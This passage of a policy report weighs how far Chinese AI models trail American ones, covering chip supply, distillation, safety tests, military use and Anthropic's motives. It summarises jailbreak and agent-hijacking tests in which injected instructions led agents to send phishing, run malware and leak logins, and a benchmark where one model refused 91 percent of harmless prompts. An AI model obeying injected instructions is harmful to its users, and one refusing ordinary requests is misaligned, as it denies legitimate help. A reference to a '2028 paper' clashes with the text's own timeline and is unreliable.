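*How far behind are open models?* analyses 17 benchmarks and also finds a longer lag on private tests (8 to 10 months) than on public ones (4 to 6 months). Developers can tune a model for a public test, or the test's questions can leak into the training data, so the private tests are probably the better guide. The difference supports Amodei's complaint at Davos that DeepSeek had optimised R1 for a short list of benchmarks.

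Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of Epoch AI's index limited to cybersecurity tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

Earlier in the year, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), put the cyber gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, and the 7-month figure from simulated networks where a model must carry out a whole attack. A later open-weight model, Kimi K3, did better but still fell well short of the strongest American models. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi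 K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, against step 11 for Zhipu's GLM-5.2, the best earlier open-weight model, and 28.5 for the strongest American models. In 41 tests of writing attack code, Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average.

| Source | Date | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
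| Amodei | January 2025 | Overall quality of V3 | 7 to 10 months |
| CAISI | April 2026 | Five fields, including private tests | About 8 months |
| UK AISI | Mid-2026 | Cyber security | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | Average since January 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber security | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General capability | 3 months |

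Most of these estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones. This roughly compares the two countries because Chinese developers make the best open-weight models. But most of the estimates miss the strong models that American companies hold back, such as Anthropic's Mythos line. They also miss closed Chinese models, and Anthropic thinks that Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models closed.

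In January 2025 Amodei predicted that export controls would have little effect on 2024's models but more on the next generation, which would need much larger clusters of chips. Nearly two years later, the American lead in models has not clearly grown. Epoch AI's average lag rose from three months to four, while the British estimate for cyber capabilities fell. Raschka's launch-day lag was 130 days for R1 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The gap may widen, since Ahmed (2026) reported in late November, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, though this is still a forecast.

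### The chips China makes

Anthropic cited estimates that Huawei would make 4 percent as much processing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent as much in 2027.

Somala and Bye (2026) reached almost the same figure for 2026 in their own estimate for Epoch AI, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* They expect Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips this year and Nvidia about 6 million. Huawei's new Ascend 950 has about a seventh of the processing power of Nvidia's B300 and half that of the H100 from 2022. With a quarter as many chips, each about a seventh as powerful, Huawei would produce a little under 4 percent of Nvidia's total processing power.

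The result depends on how one rates a chip. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, rate Huawei's older 910C at 0.76 of an H100 and Nvidia's B300 at about 2.5. On those ratings, a quarter as many 910Cs as B300s would give Huawei nearly 8 percent of the B300s' computing power. The two papers' ratings are probably based on different kinds of arithmetic, but Huawei is far behind on both.

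The 2 percent figure for 2027 is less certain. Huawei presented a faster roadmap in September 2026, four months after Anthropic cited that figure. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind Nvidia until 2030. If both companies' output grows at a steady rate, that constant delay would keep Huawei's share near 4 percent instead of letting it fall to 2.

Huawei's main handicap is its manufacturer, SMIC, which cannot buy the machines that print the densest circuits. Huawei is trying to make up for this in several ways:

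- It makes chips bigger, which raises costs and produces more defects.
- It designs them for less precise arithmetic, which gets more calculations out of the same silicon.
- It plans to stack layers of circuits, but this will not reach its AI chips until 2030. Nvidia will reportedly do the same with better layers in 2028.
- It plans to join 8,192 chips into one system, where Nvidia joins 72. Chips that are far apart in such a system exchange data more slowly.

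Cottier and Bye used satellite pictures to study Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. They counted and measured the cooling equipment, calculated how much heat it could remove, and used that to work out roughly how much power was available for chips. They estimated that the chips in operation were equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee.

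Amodei's prediction has been more accurate for computing clusters than for models. In January 2025 he thought DeepSeek's chip supply was within a factor of two or three of the big American developers'. The largest American site now has about 14 times the computing power of the Horinger site in China. The comparison is loose because the first figure covers a company's chips and the second covers individual sites. It also leaves out the chips that Chinese developers use abroad.

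### The chips China gets elsewhere

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in another issue of *The Epoch Brief* that the United States has received 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 and China about 10 percent, a ratio of about 7 to 1. Anthropic's figure of 11 to 1 is a hoped-for result that assumes tighter controls, not the present gap.

Smuggling narrows the gap by an uncertain amount. The Supermicro prosecution alone concerns $2.5 billion of servers. At Anthropic's figure of about $23,500 per H100, that would buy about 106,000 chips, with more computing power than is estimated to be running at Horinger. The true number would be lower, since servers contain much besides AI chips.

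Stewart (2026), in an October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips through Malaysia. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had already concluded in July 2025 that smuggling was eroding the American lead (CNAS 2025), and some of the smuggling it described may be the same trade.

Renting chips abroad may matter more. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report that relays the South China Morning Post, puts China's remote access to foreign chips at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. By Somala and Bye's numbers, all the chips Huawei makes this year equal about 750,000 H100s. Chinese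 companies may be getting more computing power from rented foreign chips than Huawei can supply in a year.

Calling this evasion is a little unfair, because until November 2026 American law controlled the sale of chips but not their remote use. The forecast for 2027 dates from October, before the new rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies. If regulators enforce that rule, the 2.8 million figure will probably be too high.

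Chinese executives say they are short of chips. Anthropic quotes one at a large cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge", and reports that others fear falling further behind. It dismisses Chinese officials and state media who call the controls futile, saying they are probably trying to influence Washington. The executives have motives too, since they want to buy the chips and a shortage is a convenient excuse for a weaker model. But their account is more believable because it matches the production figures and satellite pictures.

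### How much the chip gap should cost

If chips alone determined the lag, it would be the time the leading models' compute takes to grow by a factor equal to the compute gap. This estimate assumes that both countries' developers use equally good methods and that each country's leading developer has a proportionate share of the chips. The lag in years is then log(gap) ÷ log(yearly growth).

Amodei's guess that costs fall 4x a year gives a low estimate of that growth. A higher estimate includes the increase in chips. Bogaart and colleagues report that additions of computing capacity are growing about 2.5x a year, which would bring the total to 10x. That counts some hardware gains twice, so the true rate is probably between 4x and 10x.

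| Compute gap | Lag at 4x growth a year | Lag at 10x growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 14 months | 8 months |
| 7 times | 17 months | 10 months |
| 11 times | 21 months | 12 months |

Most measured lags are three to eight months, and the longest are ten. The table gives a lag of 10 to 17 months for the measured sevenfold gap in chips, so Chinese models are probably closer than the chip gap would predict. The last row shows where Anthropic's target of 12 to 24 months could come from, if tighter controls produced an elevenfold gap and nothing else made up for it.

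*Why America Wins*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, examines why a fivefold American advantage leaves China only three to six months behind. It attributes this partly to both countries dividing their chips among many companies. A Chinese developer that concentrates its chips on one model can compete with an American one that has more chips but also has to serve far more customers.

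The project also tentatively estimates that controls make compute about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies. In 2025, Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies did. Together, the higher price and lower spending imply a compute gap of about 6.4 times, close to the measured 7. By the formula above, the price increase accounts for only two to four months of the lag, less than lack of money does.

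Brookings also names limited capital as a constraint, alongside chip controls. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI in 2025. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in his Interconnects essay *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that the long-term gap depends more on economics than on ability, because revenue pays for the next round of investment.

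But the effects of money and export controls are hard to separate. Controls limit which chips a company can buy with the money it has, and a company short of chips cannot serve enough customers to earn much. The two-to-four-month figure is therefore a low estimate of the effect of controls.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) adds that controls affect a whole ecosystem more than any single training run. A determined company can usually get enough chips for one good model, but a country has more trouble getting enough for many laboratories, their experiments and hundreds of millions of users. If RAND is right, a good Chinese model is weak evidence that the controls have failed, and test scores are a poor measure of their effect.

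### Do controls help China's chip industry?

Critics of the controls argue that they send customers to Huawei and teach Chinese engineers to economise.

Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, cites New York Times reporting that Huawei, which Trump tried to cripple in his first term, is now central to China's AI effort. Anthropic replies that Beijing started its Made in China 2025 programme and its national chip fund years before the AI chip controls, yet both have left China dependent on foreign technology. Beijing's own limits on H200 imports also send customers to Huawei.

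Both sides could be right, since controls can increase Huawei's sales and still leave it four years behind. Somala and Bye think China is unlikely to make its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. If controls have led China to develop that industry sooner, the downside would appear then. Amodei accepts that tradeoff because he expects the critical years to come first.

Some evidence suggests that Chinese models are cheap to run. UK AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4 Pro, though V4 Pro got less far, and the price of using a model is not the same as the cost of running it. The advantage was smaller when CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a model of similar ability. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53 percent less to 41 percent more.

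The low prices of Chinese models do not show that export controls caused the savings, since any developer gains from a cheaper design. If researchers need chips to test new methods, as Anthropic argues, a shortage also slows the research that is supposed to make up for it.

### What distillation adds

After its first stage of training, on an enormous amount of text, a language model still does not reliably reason through problems, use software tools or recover from its mistakes. Later training teaches these skills. A developer can use a stronger model's answers as demonstrations and train on them much as it trained on ordinary text, by making each next word more likely.

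Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, lets a developer skip much of the trial and error of reinforcement learning, where every failed attempt uses computing power. Anthropic quotes a former ByteDance researcher who described distillation as a shortcut that lets Chinese laboratories avoid building their own data pipelines.

An outsider learns less from each answer than the model's developer could, because the developer can see the probability the model assigned to every possible next word. The outsider sees only the answer's text and, with Claude, only a summary of the reasoning.

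DeepSeek's R1 report from January 2025 describes training a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters in two ways. The model solved 47 percent of the problems on the AIME mathematics competition after reinforcement learning alone, and 72.6 percent after training on answers written by R1. About 800,000 examples from R1 were enough to train DeepSeek's whole set of distilled models.

The student model in that experiment was small, and DeepSeek had full access to the teacher's reasoning. A laboratory copying Claude has a much larger student and sees less of its teacher's reasoning. DeepSeek concluded that distillation was cheap and effective, but that going beyond the frontier would probably take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. Distillation can help a company stay close behind, but it is much less useful for getting ahead because somebody has to build the teacher first.

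The scale of the alleged copying suggests where it could matter. The table compares the total, at an assumed 2,000 tokens per exchange, with V3's pretraining text and DeepSeek's 800,000 examples.

| Exchanges with Claude | Tokens | Share of V3's 14.8 trillion | Compared with 800,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 (DeepSeek, February disclosure) | 0.3 billion | 0.002 percent | About a fifth |
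| 28.8 million (Alibaba, June letter) | 58 billion | 0.4 percent | 36 times |
| 151 million (Alibaba, September report) | 302 billion | 2 percent | 189 times |

Even Alibaba's total is small compared with the text used to pretrain a large model, so it could not have given Qwen much of its general knowledge, but it is very large for the later stages of training. The estimate could be far off, because a long programming task may use many times the assumed 2,000 tokens and many exchanges may have been useless for training.

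DeepSeek's February total was too small to explain much by itself, although 150,000 well-chosen exchanges could improve a grading system. The total also excludes anything DeepSeek collected from OpenAI's or Google's models.

In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) agreed with Anthropic on the importance of copying, concluding that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. It added that American companies also supply training data for Chinese models, a practice that would continue even if distillation stopped.

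A direct test of how much copying helps would train the same large model twice, with and without Claude's answers. Only the Chinese developers have the data to do this, and they have no reason to publish the result. The available evidence is indirect, and some of it points against a large role for copying. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to reason well through reinforcement learning alone, though web text written by other models may have contributed to its base model.

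GLM-5.3 is a more recent example. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), a study published by Anthropic, found that the model can build complete software attacks on its own. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to do this, about five months earlier. By Anthropic's account, nobody tried to copy Mythos, and Zhipu gave up on Fable and turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model. GLM-5.3 may have gained some of its abilities from those two models. But UK AISI had already found the previous version, GLM-5.2, about equal to Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks, so further progress must have come from the other American model or from Zhipu's own work.

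### Which explanations the data can separate

China is short of chips. Estimates from production and satellite images agree on this, and controls on chipmaking equipment are a large part of the reason. Foreign chips fairly clearly make up much of the shortfall. If the estimates of offshore chip renting are even half right, the supply from abroad is comparable to Huawei's.

But a good model takes more than chips. Amazon can buy as many chips as it can afford, yet its open-weight model Ergo is 177 days behind the frontier on Raschka's measure, about three months further back than Kimi K3.1 Pro. One company's model is weak evidence, but it suggests that Moonshot's researchers deserve some of the credit for Kimi's smaller gap.

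Separating the effects of talent and distillation is much harder, because the same companies have both. Comparing companies helps a little. Anthropic attributed far more distillation exchanges to Alibaba than to Moonshot or Zhipu, yet Moonshot has the best open-weight model overall and Zhipu has the best one for cyber security. If the amount of distillation largely determined quality, Alibaba should lead. This comparison would be misleading if Moonshot and Zhipu distilled other American models more, or chose their questions better.

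A better test may come in 2027. American developers tightened their defences against distillation in the second half of 2026, and data centres that serve Chinese companies have until mid-February to obtain licences. Losing access to Claude's answers should affect the next few Chinese releases, since developers use fresh answers for each model. Losing rented chips should take longer to show, because training runs already under way can finish. If the gap widens quickly, that would suggest Chinese models had relied on distillation to keep up, while a slower widening would suggest they had relied on rented chips. But as Parekh notes, Washington and the American laboratories moved against smuggling, renting and copying at almost the same time, so it may be hard to tell which measure caused even a clear change in the gap.

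## Tests of Chinese models' safety and evidence of military use

Anthropic would worry less about a lead of only a few months if Chinese laboratories were as careful as American ones and their models did not strengthen the Chinese state. In its 2028 paper, Anthropic argued that Chinese laboratories' safety practices fall short of American ones and that the Chinese army is already buying Chinese AI. Outsiders can check much of the first claim by questioning the models, but the second is harder to check because armies seldom publish how they use software.

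### The 2025 test of DeepSeek

Anthropic's main number comes from CAISI, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, including Anthropic's Opus 4. The testers sent openly malicious requests along with a common jailbreak, a prompt worded to get around a model's refusals. R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, complied with 94 percent of the requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

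CAISI also tested "agent hijacking", in which an attacker slips instructions into a task to divert the model from what its user wanted. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to obey the attacker. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details.

The jailbreak test measures how easily a user can trick a model into complying, not whether the answers would help a criminal. A score of 8 percent also doesn't make a model secure. If each attempt at a request had an independent 8 percent chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 57 percent of the time (1 − 0.92^10). Real attempts are not independent, but skilled attackers get past safeguards about half the time in ten tries, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).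 American safeguards still made attackers work harder than DeepSeek's, which hardly slowed them.

CAISI is not a neutral party, since Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted." In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a former State Department official recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but that indecision among Commerce Department leaders kept the results internal for months. So politics affected at least when the public learned of the tests.

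Others got similar results, however. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on R1 and all worked. The same prompts worked on OpenAI's o1-preview 26 percent of the time.

### Tests from 2026

DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in 2026, refuses more than its predecessors when nobody is trying to trick it. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), a study by the research organisation FAR.AI, found that it rejected every direct request for help with subjects such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. With jailbreaks, 98 to 100 percent of the requests succeeded, and the model stayed nearly as capable as usual. One jailbreak, already public for an earlier DeepSeek model, worked without changes. The researchers used DeepSeek's own online service, so any filters the company adds there did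 not stop them.

Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives mixed results:

| Test | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|
| 30 requests with a clearly malicious hacking purpose, with and without public jailbreaks | Refused most of them |
| Ten tasks of writing software attacks, with no malicious purpose stated | Never refused |
| Sensitive biology questions | Answered fewer than other Chinese models, but many more than American ones |
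| 31 public hijacking attacks | Never hijacked |
| An automated search for new hijacking attacks | Held out longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as closed American ones |

Jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. But the test had only 30 hacking requests, so a single answer moves the score by more than three percentage points. The test also ran the American models with the extra filters their developers provide to the public, and the Chinese models with none, as they would run for someone who downloads them. This is a fair comparison of what a stranger can get from each model, but it is weaker evidence of how carefully each company runs its own service.

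The evidence on Moonshot's Kimi models is mixed. Anthropic cited an independent assessment from April 2026 that found Kimi K2.5 refused requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons far less often than American frontier models did. Its successor, K2.6, was one of nine models that refused at least 95 percent of clearly dangerous biology prompts in *RefusalBench*, which tests how well models tell dangerous questions from harmless ones. But K2.6 also refused 91 percent of the harmless prompts, while Grok 4.20, from the American company xAI, refused 3 percent.

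But when CAISI tested K2.6 alongside GLM-5.2 that July, the other Chinese models answered more sensitive biology questions than GLM-5.2 did. The two tests may have used very different questions, or K2.6 may have had a filter in one of them. Either way, a model that refuses to help nearly every biologist is not well calibrated, so a high refusal rate alone is a poor measure of safety.

*ELBench* (2026), a test for educational uses, shows a similar split. Chinese models refused 94.7 to 99.7 percent of the requests in its refusal tests, some of which concern harms specific to one region, while American models refused 39.5 to 50.4 percent. But when the testers tried to trick the models, GPT-5.4 scored 100 percent and Claude 90.2 percent, while several Chinese models scored between 40 and 70 percent. Together with the FAR.AI results, this suggests that Chinese developers train their models to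 refuse, but that many of those refusals fail when someone tries to trick the models.

### How open weights change the question

All these results understate what a determined person can do with an open-weight model. CAISI describes its scores as a lower bound on misuse because users can remove the safeguards. The developer can't patch copies that people have already downloaded. Better refusals still discourage casual misuse, but the risk from a skilled attacker depends on how capable the model is.

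Chinese models are becoming more capable of cyberattacks. UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and that it completed their 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result applies to small, poorly protected systems. Four publicly available closed models have also completed the attack.

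American open-weight models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss and Meta's Muse Glimmer, have the same weakness. Part of the gap Anthropic describes is therefore between open and closed models, though that divide often matches the one between American and Chinese models because Chinese companies release stronger models openly.

Tech Policy Press infers from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that Chinese officials did not consider their open distribution unacceptable. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, thinks Beijing may introduce "tiered governance" for such models.

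Some developers have become more careful. In autumn 2026, *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, covered Zhipu's staged release of GLM-5.3 and new limits on Kimi's use for cyberattacks.

### What Chinese laboratories do about safety

Anthropic also wrote that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025, and that none had published results for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. A laboratory can test without publishing, so this is stronger evidence of secrecy than of carelessness, but outsiders cannot rely on tests they haven't seen.

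For its broader *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute asked seven experts, including the head of a Beijing institute for AI safety, to grade nine companies on 37 indicators. The Future of Life Institute's president is Max Tegmark, the critic of the entente strategy.

| Company | Country | Grade | Score out of 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | United States | C | 2.28 |
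| Google DeepMind | United States | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | United States | D+ | 1.32 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | China | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | United States | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 |

The three leading American companies scored well above every Chinese one, and none of the Chinese companies had published a safety framework. But Zhipu and Alibaba scored higher than xAI and Mistral, and the Future of Life Institute concluded that poor safety is a global problem, not a regional one. It also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. Some of them cited competitors. These changes, including Anthropic's own, support the company's argument that close competition makes companies less careful.

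Several Chinese companies signed a round of safety commitments, although DeepSeek was absent from the second round, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. The article found that none of the Chinese signatories of the 2024 international pledges made in Seoul had fulfilled them, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. The strongest Chinese effort it describes came from the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, which published a framework with Concordia AI for managing the most serious risks, and accompanying test results.

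Some of the most persuasive evidence for Anthropic's premise comes from China. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reported that a state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The think tank had no obvious reason to make Chinese models look bad. However, state-affiliated testers mostly withhold the models' names, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), so customers can't use the results to choose a safer model.

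China's government increasingly addresses extreme risks in its guidance but has turned little of that guidance into binding law. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework said much more about open models and catastrophic risks than the first. A third version followed in September 2026. An article on AI added to the Cybersecurity Law created no new binding duties for developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

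*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Asia Society, 2026) describes a similar pattern, based on what people told the Asia Society at China's main AI conference in July 2026. The laboratories appear to treat safety mostly as complying with regulators, who care most about political content. Several people also argued that American chip controls make Chinese AI less safe by leaving laboratories less computing power for testing. They had a reason to say this, because removing the controls was one of their main goals. Sending a model 30 malicious requests takes almost no computing power, so a shortage cannot explain why a company would skip such a test. The argument is more plausible for long tests of agents, which need far more of it.

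### Censorship and surveillance

Censorship is the best-documented way Chinese models serve the state. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as American models. The advocacy group Human Rights in China (2026) reports that China increasingly writes political requirements into its technical standards for generative AI. The companies may only be obeying the rules, but that doesn't change the answers users get.

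The former official writing in Just Security claimed that CAISI had found Chinese models' alignment with the party deepening with every new release, in Mandarin, English and other languages. CAISI's test of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking does not fit that claim. The model censored its answers in Chinese about as heavily as R1-0528 did, but censored relatively little in English, Spanish and Arabic.

The article also cites a finding by the security firm CrowdStrike that R1 was up to 50% more likely to write seriously insecure code when a prompt mentioned subjects the party considers sensitive. That could be sabotage, or it could be an unintended effect of training the model to avoid those subjects.

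On surveillance, Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where state security agencies have used facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications against ethnic minorities. This shows how the government uses the tools it has, but most of them predate today's language models and did not come from DeepSeek or Moonshot.

The cases in Anthropic's misuse reports are more relevant because they include police and state security staff who wanted to use a language model to monitor dissidents. Those users were working with Claude, so their cases are evidence of demand that Chinese models could meet, but not of what Chinese laboratories have supplied.

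### Evidence of military use

Anthropic wrote that the army was buying commercial Chinese AI, including DeepSeek models "deployed to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles" and to support cyberattacks. It named no unit, contract or exercise. Such claims can rest on evidence of very different strength:

- A research paper by military engineers shows that they tried a model, perhaps only in a simulation.
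- A tender shows that a unit wants to buy a system, and may describe features that no supplier can deliver.
- A contract shows a purchase, but not whether the system worked.
- A record of an exercise or operation would show actual use.

Anthropic's word "deployed" implies evidence of the last kind, but its description would also fit a trial. The former official in Just Security also says the Chinese military has adopted these models, but gives no example. Anthropic's logs contain one small piece of direct evidence, which is that the person it judged likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military believed they were using Kimi. The Chinese weapons teams in its reports were using Claude.

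The army's use of a model would also reveal little about its developer, because any armed force can download DeepSeek's models without the company's help or knowledge. A more serious accusation is that companies assist the army directly. According to the Future of Life Institute, American officials have accused leading Chinese firms of military ties, which Alibaba and Zhipu deny. Zhipu's place on the Entity List and the recommendation to add DeepSeek show what American agencies believe, and the agencies may have intelligence that they cannot publish.

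The American military also uses American models. The Future of Life Institute found that between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all dropped earlier bans on military use and sought defence partnerships. Its reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

Military use alone therefore can't make Chinese laboratories more dangerous than American ones. Anthropic's case has to rest on which government uses the models and what limits apply. Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of Claude because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it lost the contract. The refusal is evidence that an American company can set limits, and Anthropic cited no comparable refusal by a Chinese company.

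But those limits still permit many military uses. When interviewers asked Amodei about Claude's possible role in a strike that had reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used the system. He added that the use did not violate Anthropic's red lines, because a human had made the final decision.

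## Whether the position serves Anthropic's commercial interest

Anthropic would probably profit if the US government did everything it asks for on China. Chinese open-weight models are its cheapest competition, and tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would weaken them. Chips that Nvidia can't sell in China may go to American buyers, including Anthropic. Alarm about AI can also lead to safety rules that a rich company can afford and a small rival can't. Critics therefore suspect that Anthropic presents its business interest as national security.

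### Who makes the charge

The best-known accuser is the venture capitalist David Sacks. In October 2025, replying to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, he accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also held Anthropic "principally responsible" for a wave of state AI laws that he thought was hurting start-ups. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended the company, and Amodei published a rebuttal that stressed his agreement with Vice President JD Vance (Nolan 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

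Chamath Palihapitiya, an investor who hosts the All-In podcast with Sacks, has also accused Anthropic of self-interest. He said in October 2025 that his company had moved much of its work to a rival model, Moonshot's Kimi K2, partly because it was far cheaper than Claude. Chinese commentators see Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled customers and its distillation accusations as protection for American companies. Backers of open models, such as LeCun, suspect that Anthropic wants to regulate free alternatives out of the market.

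Sacks's complaint about start-ups is the weakest of these. California's SB 53, the main state law that Anthropic endorsed in 2025, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which excludes nearly all start-ups. The complaint about China is harder to answer, because the policies Anthropic wants are meant to hold back the Chinese companies it competes with.

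### What the China policies cost and earn

Anthropic's main sacrifice is the revenue from Chinese-controlled customers, which an executive put at hundreds of millions of dollars. But its own filing suggests it may have kept much of that money through customers who evaded its ban on them.

Even the full amount would be small compared with the company's market value. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, according to Fortune (2026), and it then filed for a public share sale. A 1 percent change in that valuation is $9.65 billion. If the China policies made investors slightly more confident that Claude would stay ahead of cheap rivals, existing shareholders would gain far more than the company gave up. Nobody has shown that investors reason this way, but the comparison makes the lost revenue weak evidence that the policies were a financial sacrifice.

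Competition from cheap models also gives Anthropic a strong reason to want a longer lead. Programmers can replace Claude with a Chinese model without changing their tools. Many will ask whether Claude's extra quality is worth the higher price when the best open-weight model is three months behind, but fewer would if it were 12 to 24 months behind.

OpenAI and Google face the same Chinese competitors, but the trade group they belong to lobbied against the 2026 chip bills, and Anthropic resigned from the group over that position. The year before, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud unit had backed the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers like them priority for chips. Self-interest can explain that support more easily than it can explain why Anthropic also backed the 2026 bills, which most of its peers thought would harm American technology companies. One possible explanation is that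 Anthropic depends more than its peers do on selling access to its models.

Anthropic has also risked its relationship with Nvidia, which supplies some of its chips and agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Two months later, at Davos, Amodei condemned Nvidia's H200 sales to China.

### The refusal to the Pentagon

Anthropic's clearest acceptance of a large risk was in a dispute with the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the department allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

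The Pentagon wanted the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible in surveillance.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline,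 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth also barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military.

The $200 million agreement was a small loss, averaging $100 million a year, or about 0.7 percent of Anthropic's annualised revenue of roughly $14 billion in February 2026. The ban on contractors threatened far more revenue, since large companies that buy Claude often have defence contracts too. Anthropic knew about the threat when it refused, and could not count on a court to block the ban. The refusal did win it support in court briefs from retired officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Such goodwill helps with recruitment, but risking the company's largest customers for it would have been reckless.

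The refusal is weaker evidence of Anthropic's motives on China. One of the two limits protects Americans from their own government, and the other concerns weapons that Claude might operate badly. Neither stops the Pentagon from using Claude to spy on or hack China. Anthropic could be acting on principle in one dispute and on commercial interest in the other.

The litigation is still open. The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two different laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court:

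- **California.** On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin struck down the first designation and the wider ban on contractors. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company.
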